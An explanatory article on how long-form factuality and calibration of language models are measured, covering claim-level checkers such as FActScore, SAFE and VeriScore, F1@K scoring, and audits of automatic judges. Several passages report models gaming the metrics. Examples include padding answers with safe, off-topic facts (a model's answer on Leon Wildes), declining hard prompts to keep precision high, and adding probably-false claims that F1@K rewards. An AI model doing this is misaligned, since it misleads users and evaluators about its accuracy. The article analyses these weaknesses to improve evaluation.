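# Calibration of long-form factuality in instruction-tuned language models

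## Factual errors and confidence in long answers

When someone asks a large language model for a biography or the history of a town, the model writes several paragraphs containing dozens of factual statements, some of which may be false. Researchers count the false statements to measure long-form factuality, and they study calibration by testing whether the model's confidence in each statement matches the chance that it is true. When the two match, a reader can use the confidence to decide which statements to check and which to leave out.

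### From base model to instruction-tuned model

Developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict each next word or fragment of a word. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output begins correctly with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training the same base model further, responds to the same words with only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

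That further training turns a base model into an instruction-tuned model. Developers first collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses word by word, as in the earlier phase. People then compare several answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores well, using reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described this sequence for OpenAI's GPT-3 and introduced the resulting models as InstructGPT. Many developers have since added a stage that bases rewards on checks a program can make, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

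In this basic form, the recipe has no step that checks the individual facts in a biography. The reward model gives the whole response a single score. It is trained on human preferences, and people may not have preferred the more accurate response.

Companies put instruction-tuned models into their products because a base model may well continue a question with more questions. Base models go mostly to researchers and developers, so the errors that reach the public come from instruction-tuned models.

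### What counts as a hallucination

A model's false statements are usually called hallucinations. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use the term for fluent text that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. These two faults do not always occur together. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give the example of a user who supplies a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. If the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, someone who works on summarization would call the answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering would not, because it is true.

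The two faults also need different checks. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, an article reports that a company missed analysts' revenue expectations, but the model's summary states that the company exceeded them. A reader can find this error by comparing the summary with the article, without knowing anything else about the company. But if a model working without a source document answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the reader has to consult other sources to find that Jon Fosse won it. Researchers call a contradiction of the supplied text an intrinsic hallucination. They use "extrinsic" less consistently. In work on summarization, it meant a statement that the document neither supports nor refutes, and that might well be true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for contradictions of the training data or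 of external reality.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) want to reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or training data, and to call false claims about the world failures of factuality. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The answer is wrong because Paris had held the Games by then, but it is consistent with the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. They do count a confident description of a Hong Kong bookstore that never existed. The two errors need different remedies. A model can avoid inventing a bookstore by declining to answer, but it needs new information to name Paris.

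The narrower definition is hard to apply to long answers because outsiders can seldom search a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues themselves build test questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Most studies of long-form factuality also check statements against Wikipedia or the web, so they measure whether statements are false, or at least unsupported by a trusted source. Knowing that the training data were out of date also doesn't help a reader who has been misled about the Olympics.

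Factual accuracy also depends heavily on whether the model can look things up. In closed-book answering, it has only what it learned in training, while with search or user-supplied documents it can also draw on those texts. Both settings are common. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), ChatGPT has web browsing on by default, while many requests through OpenAI's API don't use it. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* reports that the share of false claims in biographies is 24.2% for o3, a reasoning model from 2025, and 3.7% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking. With web access, the shares fall to 5.7% and 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

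Search does not eliminate errors, since a model can misreport a page it has found. In *FActScore*, a study of machine-written biographies by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), the search-based service PerplexityAI wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been named the International League's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been its Pitcher of the Week. A search-based answer can at least cite a page, whereas the model's own confidence may be a reader's only warning of an error in a closed-book answer.

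### One biography, six claims

The short biography below of Adam Tauman Kalai, first author on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, is a composite. Kalai and colleagues got its false details from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025, with no web search.

> Adam Tauman Kalai is a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI in 2025. Kalai completed a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002 with a dissertation entitled "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". Kalai's birthday is 3 July.

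One way to judge a passage is to split it into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information and that a reader can check separately.

| Atomic claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Kalai is a computer scientist. | True |
| Kalai worked at OpenAI in 2025. | True |
| Kalai took a PhD at Carnegie Mellon. | True |
| Kalai completed the PhD in 2002. | False: it was 2001 |
| The dissertation has the title given. | False: it has another title |
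| Kalai's birthday is 3 July. | False: it is in autumn |

Grading the whole biography as either right or wrong means marking it wrong, which ignores its three true statements and gives it the same grade as much worse passages. Asked about the same dissertation, a Llama model got the title and year wrong, and also wrongly placed the degree at MIT. GPT-4o got the university right, but both answers would be marked wrong.

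Judging sentence by sentence does not help much either, because a single sentence can mix true and false claims. The middle sentence of the biography contains one true claim and two false ones. Min and colleagues found that sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

A single verdict on a whole answer is even less useful when the answer is long. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues collected contained about 35 claims each. If a model gets 98% of its claims right and its errors are independent, the chance that all 35 claims are true is 0.98^35, or about 49%. About half of the model's biographies would therefore count as wrong, most of them because of one or two errors.

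A single confidence number has the same defect. If the Kalai biography were labeled "confidence 0.5", that could mean that about half of its claims are true, which is correct here, or that the whole passage has an even chance of being free of errors, which is far too high. Either way, the reader can't tell from the label that the university is safe to repeat but the birthday is not. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) makes this argument for attaching a confidence to each claim. It also finds that models that look well calibrated over whole responses do worse when tested claim by claim.

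### Confidence and calibration

Confidence here is a number between 0 and 1 that represents a model's estimate of how likely a claim is to be true. Chat models do not normally output this number, so researchers have to extract it, for instance by prompting the model for a rating or by checking whether the claim reappears when the model answers again. Different methods can give different numbers for the same claim.

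Good confidence estimates are easiest to explain with weather forecasts. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that day alone can't show that the forecast was wrong, because a 70% chance of rain leaves a 30% chance of none. To test the forecaster, we gather all the days with a 70% forecast and count how many were wet. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rained on about 70% of them, and if the forecasts of 10%, 20% and so on also match how often it rained. Dawid gives essentially this definition in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), and notes that applying it doesn't require knowing the "true" probability of rain on any particular day.

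In MPR News' *Understanding precipitation probabilities or POPs* (2011), a forecaster describes running this test over the summer months in Indianapolis. The forecast probabilities nearly all matched how often it rained, except that rain followed a forecast of 70% about 80% of the time, so the forecasters were underconfident at that value.

A language model's calibration is measured over many claims, as a weather forecaster's is measured over many days. About 70% of the claims to which a well-calibrated model assigns a confidence of 0.7 are true, and the share is lower if the model is overconfident. Six claims about one computer scientist are far too few to show whether a model is calibrated.

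### Three separate questions

A model's measured error rate depends on what is counted. In OpenAI's tests on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, the share of claims with an error was 65% smaller for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, while the share of responses with at least one major error was 78% smaller. The share of questions a model answers correctly also doesn't determine how often it is wrong, because it may decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that two small models answered almost the same share of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions: 24% for o4-mini and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and answered nearly all of them, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and declined to answer 52%.

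A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so even a model that is very often wrong can be well calibrated if its confidence is correspondingly low. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for some facts, calibration leads to errors. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that it has not learned. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of them wrong, provided it is calibrated in a certain weak sense, which the standard training objective favours. A model can also make few errors and be badly calibrated, for example if it is right 98% of the time but gives every claim a confidence of 0.8.

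Calibration does not guarantee that a model can tell its true claims from its false ones. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) compared two years of forecasts with records from 734 weather stations across the United States, where measurable precipitation fell in about 22% of the twelve-hour periods they checked. A forecaster who had announced a 22% chance for every period would have been well calibrated, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone tell which periods would be wet.

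The Kalai biography shows that a model can do well on one of the last two questions and badly on the other. Suppose two models write the same six claims, then thousands more biographies with the same even mixture of true and false claims. Model A gives every claim a confidence of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, because half of its claims are true, but it gives the university and the birthday the same score. Model B gives 0.98 to each true claim and 0.90 to each false one. It is grossly overconfident, because none of the claims it scores at 0.90 is true, but dropping every claim below 0.95 would remove all the errors from its biographies.

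Model B's fault is also easier to correct. Dawid mentions a common suggestion for adjusting a badly calibrated forecaster's numbers before using them. If it rains on only 20% of the days for which the forecaster says 30%, a forecast of 30% is read as 20%. Someone who had checked enough of Model B's claims could likewise read its 0.90 as a number close to zero. This adjustment can't correct Model A's fault, because it would turn every 0.5 into the same new number.

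## How a long answer is scored for factuality

Someone with the right records can check the six claims about Kalai in a few minutes. But comparing models requires checking thousands of such answers, on people and subjects the researchers know little about, so they leave most of the checking to a language model with access to Wikipedia or a search engine. The usual procedure is to split the answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, drop any that can't be checked, find evidence, judge each remaining claim against that evidence, and add up the verdicts.

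Three methods set this pattern. Min and colleagues built FActScore in 2023 to score biographies. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, and LongFact, a set of prompts on many topics. Later that year, Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced *VERISCORE*, which is designed to extract only claims that can be checked. They also criticized SAFE in some detail, though they were promoting a competing method.

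Researchers still use these methods, but usually run them with newer models. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) grades answers by FActScore's procedure with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5.

### From an answer to a list of claims

FActScore cuts the answer into sentences and has a language model break each one into atomic claims. In a biography of the performer Ylona Garcia, one sentence about her television work became eight claims, among them "ASAP is a TV show". The boundaries between claims are partly subjective. When Min and colleagues had people revise InstructGPT's lists of claims, the revisers split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

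VeriScore uses a larger unit, a single event or state together with the details needed to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is one claim, which counts as supported only if the evidence supports the founder, the date and the place. If the date were wrong, the sentence would score 0 out of 1, but it would score 2 out of 3 if the founder, date and place were separate claims.

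SAFE reuses FActScore's instructions for splitting an answer into claims almost unchanged, although they were designed for biographies. From a text about Longwood House, it produced four claims: the house is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and it is one of the best in the world. The first gives the model credit for a trivial claim, and the last two count one opinion twice.

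Next, each claim has to make sense on its own. FActScore mostly skips this step, and its lists contain claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game." This does little harm, because FActScore checks every claim against the Wikipedia article of the person named in the prompt, so it is clear who "his" refers to. SAFE uses a search engine, which lacks that context, so it makes an extra model call for every claim to replace vague references with names. VeriScore does this during extraction. The model is given the sentence, up to three sentences before it and one after, and usually the user's question, and it writes claims that already contain the names.

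The methods differ most in which claims they discard. In SAFE, a model reviews each claim again and discards those it considers irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues ran this check on a small sample of five texts. It removed 11% of the 211 claims, but they judged 58% of the removed claims to be relevant. One gave the construction date of an Italian castle, in an answer to a request for examples of beautiful castles. The other removals were tautologies and non-claims that the first step should never have produced.

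VeriScore instructs the extracting model to skip advice, fiction and subjective opinion, instead of using a separate check of this kind. The number of claims it extracts varies with the material, as it should. It finds about 2.3 per sentence when a model continues a passage from a nonfiction book, and 0.03 per sentence in invented stories.

Song and colleagues asked three annotators to compare claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore, and the annotators preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgments. This result somewhat overstates VeriScore's advantage. The researchers left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, and they told the annotators to prefer the list with the least uncheckable content, which VeriScore was built to minimize.

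### Evidence and verdicts

For each claim, the automatic version of FActScore retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia article and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false. One variant also requires the claim to pass a second test, which hides its words one at a time and measures how well a text-retrieving model can predict them. SAFE and VeriScore search the web instead. VeriScore uses the claim as the query and collects up to ten results, but it uses only the titles, links and snippets that Google displays, not the full pages.

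A claim can be true even if the chosen source does not support it. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for evidence of 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found it for three. One of the three was about the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which Google Books lists but Wikipedia did not mention.

Most claims that fail a check against search-engine snippets fail for lack of evidence. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with their search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. The other 42% were inconclusive, almost always because some part of the claim appeared in none of the results. One claim from their later tests was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era, and the researchers could neither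 confirm nor refute the claim by searching further.

Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". If 45% of a model's claims are unsupported, the share that are false may therefore be much lower. Judging how reliable these verdicts are requires auditing the scores.

### Claims that are hard to score

The procedure works best on a sentence like "Kalai completed the PhD in 2002". Other sentences cause trouble at one step or another.

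Opinions are the simplest case because the methods agree that they should not count as facts. FActScore avoids most opinions by asking only for biographies, but a few still appear. PerplexityAI copied a *Guardian* writer's praise of Chadwick Boseman's "heroic" achievements into a biography as fact, and annotators marked the claim as unsupported. If the biography had attributed the praise to the writer, the claim would have been checkable and true. VeriScore is designed not to extract opinions, and Bouchard and colleagues use a model to classify claims as objective or subjective, then score only the objective ones.

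Vague statements can raise or lower a model's score. A model could gain easy credit by padding its answers with sentences like "All My Sons has key themes", which would be true of almost any play. But the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has given money to various charities failed because his Wikipedia page did not mention it. Nobody could verify or refute a claim that "a systematic review" of sex differences in nicotine's effects appeared in a certain journal in 2019, because the claim did not identify the review.

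Sentences that assert a connection pose a different problem. Suppose a model writes that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A search may confirm the victory and the reputation without showing whether they were related. Checking those two facts separately is easy but drops the claimed connection, the only interesting part of the sentence, while checking the sentence as a whole is likely to give an inconclusive verdict.

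Answers about the wrong person are even harder to score. Asked for a biography of John Estes, one model described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. The four resulting claims are true of the actor but useless to someone who asked about John Estes. Min and colleagues had annotators label such claims "irrelevant". The label also covered claims that merely elaborate on an error, such as the claim that a program is a TV show when the person had never appeared in it.

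In FActScore, irrelevant claims count against the model. For ChatGPT, 50.0% of the labels were "supported", 27.5% "not supported" and 8.3% "irrelevant", and the rest were refusals to answer. The reported score of 58.3% is 50.0 divided by the sum of those three percentages. Excluding irrelevant claims would have raised it to 64.5%.

VeriScore would probably pass the claims about William Estes, since it searches for each claim as written and finds pages about the actor. The problem is worse when two people have exactly the same name. For example, an answer might combine a chemist's birthplace with the medals of a swimmer who shares the chemist's name. Each claim is supported by a page about one of them, so checking the claims separately misses that no single person fits the description. FActScore is less prone to this error because it checks claims against only one person's article. Even so,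 some of the disagreements between its human annotators came from confusing two people, such as Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso.

Finally, a claim can be true and on topic without answering the question. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) asked a model they were training who Leon Wildes is. The model answered that Wildes is an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore gave the answer a high score.

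*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared a Llama model with five versions trained to be more factual. In every version that wrote answers of normal length, about two fifths of the answers contained supported claims that did not address the prompt. When the researchers used a language model to withdraw credit for these claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more varied questions. These drops are upper limits because the language model also withdrew credit for many claims that human readers considered relevant.

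### Scoring in one pass

Checking claims one by one is slow. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that for a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more model calls to judge them. This takes about 100 seconds, which is tolerable for a single test but far too slow for a developer who wants to score many thousands of answers during training.

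VeriFastScore, an alternative to VeriScore, searches the web for each sentence of the answer before identifying the claims. It then gives a small Llama model the answer and all the search results, which add up to about 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of evidence. In one pass, the model lists the claims with a verdict on each. Including the searches, VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore.

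The small model learned the task from VeriScore's own output, so at best it reproduces VeriScore's verdicts, including the mistakes. It does this fairly well. Of the claims VeriScore found in new answers, the small model found 66% and gave the same verdict, found about 18% but gave a different verdict, and missed 15%. Its scores for single answers had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. When scores were averaged for each model evaluated, the correlation was 0.94, presumably because many of the differences cancel out. GPT-4o, given a few examples of the task but no special training, had a correlation of only 0.33 on single answers.

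Chen and colleagues kept VeriScore's separate steps but ran them in parallel on a large cluster. This cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

If the evidence supports S of the T claims in an answer, the answer's factual precision is S/T. FActScore is the average precision of a model's answers, excluding those in which it declined to respond.

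If answers are scored on precision alone, a model can get 100% by writing four safe sentences about a person or by declining all the difficult prompts. In a comparison of 15 models, *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) found that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 93.4%, but also declined 27% of the prompts, more than any other model. The paper therefore added a strict score, which is 1 if every claim in an answer is supported and 0 if any claim is unsupported or the model declines. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 scored highest on it.

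Training a model for precision can reduce the number of supported claims in its answers. Chen and colleagues had a Llama model write ten answers to each prompt and then trained it on the most precise one. Across six sets of test prompts, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

One would like to balance precision with recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer covers. Nobody can list every relevant fact about a person or a country, so SAFE's designers replaced the list with a number, K, and counted recall as full once the answer contains K supported claims:

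> recall = min(1, S/K)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), so it is low if either one is low. The score is 0 when S is 0. The following compares four hypothetical answers with K = 20:

| Supported claims (S) | All claims (T) | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
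| 12 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The four-sentence answer now ranks last. But the answer with 20 unsupported claims scores higher than the one with eight because it also has more supported claims. Readers might not agree with that ranking.

The score depends a good deal on K, which researchers choose in different ways. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes K as the number of supported facts a user wants. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims the tested models produced for each kind of prompt, which was 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of *supported* claims, which is normally lower. With either median, a model's score depends partly on how much the other models in the comparison wrote. The recall formula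 in *VERIFASTSCORE* differs more from the original because it divides the number of all claims, supported or not, by K. The third answer in the table would have full recall and an F1 of 0.75 under that formula.

A high K penalizes short answers even when a question needs only a short one. On a set of questions that mostly need short answers, where K was 4, Song and colleagues found that GPT-4o had a slightly larger share of supported claims than Claude 3 Haiku (74.7% against 72.7%). Haiku still scored higher because it added extra information, averaging 5.5 claims per answer against GPT-4o's 3.4.

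Chen and colleagues call K "semi-arbitrary" and prefer to report precision alongside the number of supported claims. They also object that recall can exceed 1, although the formula caps it at 1. *VeriFact* (2025) returns to the original idea of recall by comparing answers with reference facts, some of which come from human-written answers. This only works for questions with a reasonably definite answer, so *VeriFact* removes prompts such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo.

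### When a guess raises the score

F1@K also determines how sure a model should be of a claim before including it, if all it cares about is the score. As long as S is no larger than K, recall is S/K and the formula simplifies:

> F1@K = 2 × (S/T) × (S/K) / (S/T + S/K) = 2S / (T + K)

A supported claim adds 2 to the top of this fraction and 1 to the bottom, while an unsupported claim only adds 1 to the bottom. Now suppose the answer still has fewer than K supported claims, and the model is considering one more, which has a probability p of being supported. The expected score with the extra claim is 2(S + p) / (T + K + 1). This is larger than the present score if

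> p > S / (T + K)

The right-hand side is half the current F1, so to maximize its expected score, a model should add any claim whose chance of being supported is greater than that.

The third answer in the table has 12 supported claims out of 20, with K = 20. Its F1 is 0.6, so the threshold for adding a claim is 0.3. If the model correctly gives a new claim a 35% chance of being supported, adding it raises the expected score slightly, even though the claim is probably false. The score rises to 0.634 if the claim is supported and falls to 0.585 if it isn't, for an expected value of 0.602. If the score were precision alone, the claim would need a chance above 60%, the answer's current precision, to raise the expected score.

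Until an answer has K supported claims, adding a claim raises the expected F1 if the claim's probability of being supported is more than half the current F1. F1 cannot exceed 1, so this threshold is never above one half, and any claim more likely than not to be supported is worth including. Once the answer has K supported claims, recall is full and another claim can only help by raising precision, so the threshold rises sharply. With K = 20, for example, the threshold is about 0.43 for an answer with 19 supported claims out of 24, and about 0.80 after one more supported claim.

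The choice of K determines how much the score encourages guessing. For an answer with 12 supported claims out of 20, K = 32 means that adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim has more than a 23% chance of being supported. Amatya and colleagues describe a training method, FactAlign, that uses K = 100, which lowers this threshold to 10%. With K = 11, the answer already has full recall, and the threshold is about 60%.

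Whether a claim helps the score depends on whether the scoring program finds support for it, so an obscure true fact is riskier to include than a famous one. The safest claims to include are textbook statements with little bearing on the question, such as the facts about immigration law in the answer on Leon Wildes.

### What the prompts ask

A score also depends on the prompts. Using the same scoring method, Chen and colleagues measured DeepSeek V3's precision at 75.0% on LongFact and 22.3% on the hard part of another prompt set, FACTORY.

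FActScore's prompts ask for a biography of a named person. Min and colleagues chose 183 people for human checking and another 500 for automatic scoring. All of them have Wikipedia pages, which favors models that have learned Wikipedia's content well. The selection is still demanding, because the researchers drew evenly from every combination of five levels of fame and four world regions. Obscure people therefore count as much as celebrities, although users presumably ask about celebrities far more often.

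LongFact is broader and easier than biography prompts. GPT-4 wrote its prompts, which cover 38 topics and ask about specific objects or general concepts in enough depth to need several paragraphs. Model-written questions tend to be about subjects in the model's training data, so the set probably favors well-documented subjects. All 16 models that Song and colleagues tested had a higher F1@K on LongFact than on biographies. GPT-4o scored 86.7 on LongFact and 56.7 on biographies, while the small Gemma-2B scored 60.7 and 4.6. Six of the topics consist mostly of "who is" questions, so LongFact is less varied than the number of topics suggests.

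Two other sets start from what people have typed into chatbots. Zhao and colleagues extracted 7,917 names of people, places, products and other things from a million real conversations and asked models to write a paragraph about each. About 52% of the names have no Wikipedia page, and models made more errors on those. The researchers used GPT-4o to remove ambiguous names, and they also dropped names for which they found no usable web page. This filtering makes the scoring more reliable but leaves out some of the cases in which a model is most likely to make errors.

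*FactBench* (2024) selects unedited user prompts on which strong models often gave incorrect or inconclusive answers. Its hardest tier has 532 prompts. This selection puts the models used for it at a disadvantage, along with any others that share their weaknesses. It may also pick up prompts that are difficult mainly for the checker, because good evidence is hard to find. *FACTORY* (2025) is also meant to be difficult, but people verified its prompts. Chen and colleagues put the precision of leading models on it at roughly 40%.

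Bang and colleagues generate new prompts from Wikipedia for every evaluation in LongWiki, the long-answer part of HalluLens, to reduce the risk that models have seen the test in training. They deliberately give models trained on Wikipedia an advantage because they are testing consistency with the training data. Because the test changes each time, however, results are comparable only if scores vary little from one version to the next.

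Bouchard and colleagues' FactScore-STEM-Geo tests models on facts about 100 chemical elements, 100 scientific laws, 100 nerves of the human body and 100 mountains, rather than about people. In each category they chose the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles, whereas FActScore spread its subjects evenly across levels of fame. Despite this choice, the set isn't much easier than biographies. Five models had between 68% and 74% of their claims supported on it, and between 65% and 79% on biographies.

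Newer prompt sets often reuse prompts from older ones. FastFact-Bench, which *ElementCheck* (2026) uses to test scoring methods, takes 80 prompts from each of five earlier sets, including FActScore's biographies and LongFact, so the subjects chosen for those sets still affect current results.

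## How reliable the factuality scores are

A verdict can be wrong because the evidence has gaps, because the checking model misreads a search result, or because a web page contains the same error as the claim. To estimate how often verdicts are wrong, researchers have people check some of the same claims.

### Automatic checkers against people

SAFE's designers made the original case for automatic checking in 2024. Their program gave the same verdict as human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*. The designers also examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE correct in 76, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. If that sample was typical, and both sides were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right on about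 93% of the facts and the annotators on at most 79%.

The designers called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field's claims, replied that the word might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. SAFE may also have had better evidence. Song and colleagues point out that its designers tested it only on FActScore's biographies. The annotators of those biographies had to work from Wikipedia pages chosen for them, while SAFE could search the web.

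In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three annotators who could use the whole internet checked each of 786 facts from biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority of annotators on 84% of the facts and FActScore on 70%. For example, FActScore rejected a true statement in a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because the fact is in Wikipedia's article on the film but not in its article on Flaherty. The paper's own checker, BAFE, agreed with the majority on 89% of the facts. It tries a Wikipedia page first and searches Google only for claims the page does not support.

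### An audit of 300 claims

These agreement rates don't show whether a checker mostly accepts false claims or rejects true ones. Amatya and colleagues provide evidence on this in a smaller audit of VeriScore, using claims from answers by their Llama model and its five retrained versions. Two of the researchers independently labeled the same 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models. Two hundred came from biographies and the rest from answers to more varied questions, with at most one claim per answer. The researchers balanced the sample so that VeriScore had accepted about half of the claims and a language model had judged about half of them relevant to the prompt.

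For each claim, the annotators saw the prompt, the sentence the claim came from, the neighboring sentences, and up to ten search results. For biographies they also saw passages from the person's Wikipedia article. They did not see the automatic labels. They had to label each claim "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell from evidence" without using their own knowledge or searching further. The researchers counted "cannot tell" as unsupported, as VeriScore does.

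Both annotators thought that 24 of the 300 items were not claims. VeriScore sometimes extracts fragments, such as the bare song titles it took from a biography of the musician Mindy Smith and marked as supported. On the claims that both annotators labeled, they agreed with each other 78% of the time. VeriScore agreed with one of them 80% of the time and with the other 75%, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

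VeriScore's errors were mostly rejections of claims that the search results supported. Where the annotators agreed, it was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

### What a precision of 0.35 could mean

The original Llama model had a measured precision of 0.35 on biographies. Suppose that 97% of the accepted claims really have support, and so do 35% of the rejected ones. The corrected precision is then

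> 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 0.57

By this estimate, more than half of the model's claims have support, but VeriScore found support for only about a third. The size of the correction depends on several assumptions.

The most doubtful assumption is that the rates from the claims on which the annotators agreed also hold for the rest. VeriScore's overall accuracy on the 203 agreed claims was 84%. Since it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected, it must have accepted about 120 and rejected about 80. The full sample contained roughly 150 of each, so the 65% figure leaves out almost half of the rejected claims, and these are probably the harder ones to judge. The corrected precision would be about 0.46 if none of the missing rejected claims had support, and about 0.76 if all of them did. The 65% figure is also based on only about 80 claims, so it could easily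 be off by ten points through chance, which would move the corrected precision by six or seven points.

The calculation also applies rates from a mixed sample to one model's biographies. VeriScore marked 62% of the same model's claims as supported on the more varied questions. If a larger share of claims on those questions is truly supported than in the biographies, then the same is probably true of the claims VeriScore rejected, and the pooled rate overstates how many rejected biography claims have support.

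Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain why such a correction does not transfer well. The share of rejected claims that have support depends on how many claims had support to begin with. They recommend using two other rates, which they expect to stay the same when the same checker is used on new material. Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. If the 0.57 above is right, 57 of every 100 claims have support and VeriScore accepts 34 of them, for a sensitivity of 60%. Of the other 43, it rejects 42, for a specificity of 98%. Their correction is

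> corrected precision = (measured precision + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a weaker model with a measured precision of 0.20, the first method gives 0.20 × 0.97 + 0.80 × 0.35, or 0.47. The formula gives 0.18 / 0.58, or 0.31. The two methods match at 0.35 by construction, but differ by 16 points at 0.20.

Even sensitivity and specificity may change with the material. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five automatic judges, models that check claims against supplied documents rather than web pages, and found large differences between datasets. They then estimated one judge's error rates on text from one model and used them to correct the judge's scores for other models. This reduced the average error in the estimated rate of unsupported claims from 14.4 to 7.2 points on one set of answers to questions, but raised it from 3.9 to 15.3 points on news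 summaries. The correction was worst when they estimated the rates on text from the most accurate model, which had made too few errors for a good estimate of how well the judge detects them.

The annotators judged only whether the evidence supported each claim, so even the corrected figure does not measure the share of claims that are true. A true claim counted as unsupported if the search results did not cover it. This could matter a lot, since outright contradictions were rare in Song and colleagues' earlier check.

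### How the setup changes the score

Amatya and colleagues also measured how much the scores depend on choices unrelated to the model under test. The table shows results for biographies written by the original Llama model.

| Change in scoring | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check against Wikipedia instead of the web | Precision | 0.351 | 0.140 |
| Credit only relevant claims | Precision | 0.351 | 0.283 |
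| Raise K from 5 to 29 | F1@K | 0.442 | 0.331 |

Four of the five trained versions still wrote full biographies. Three of them had precision within 1.3 points of the original model's, and the fourth's was 7 points lower.

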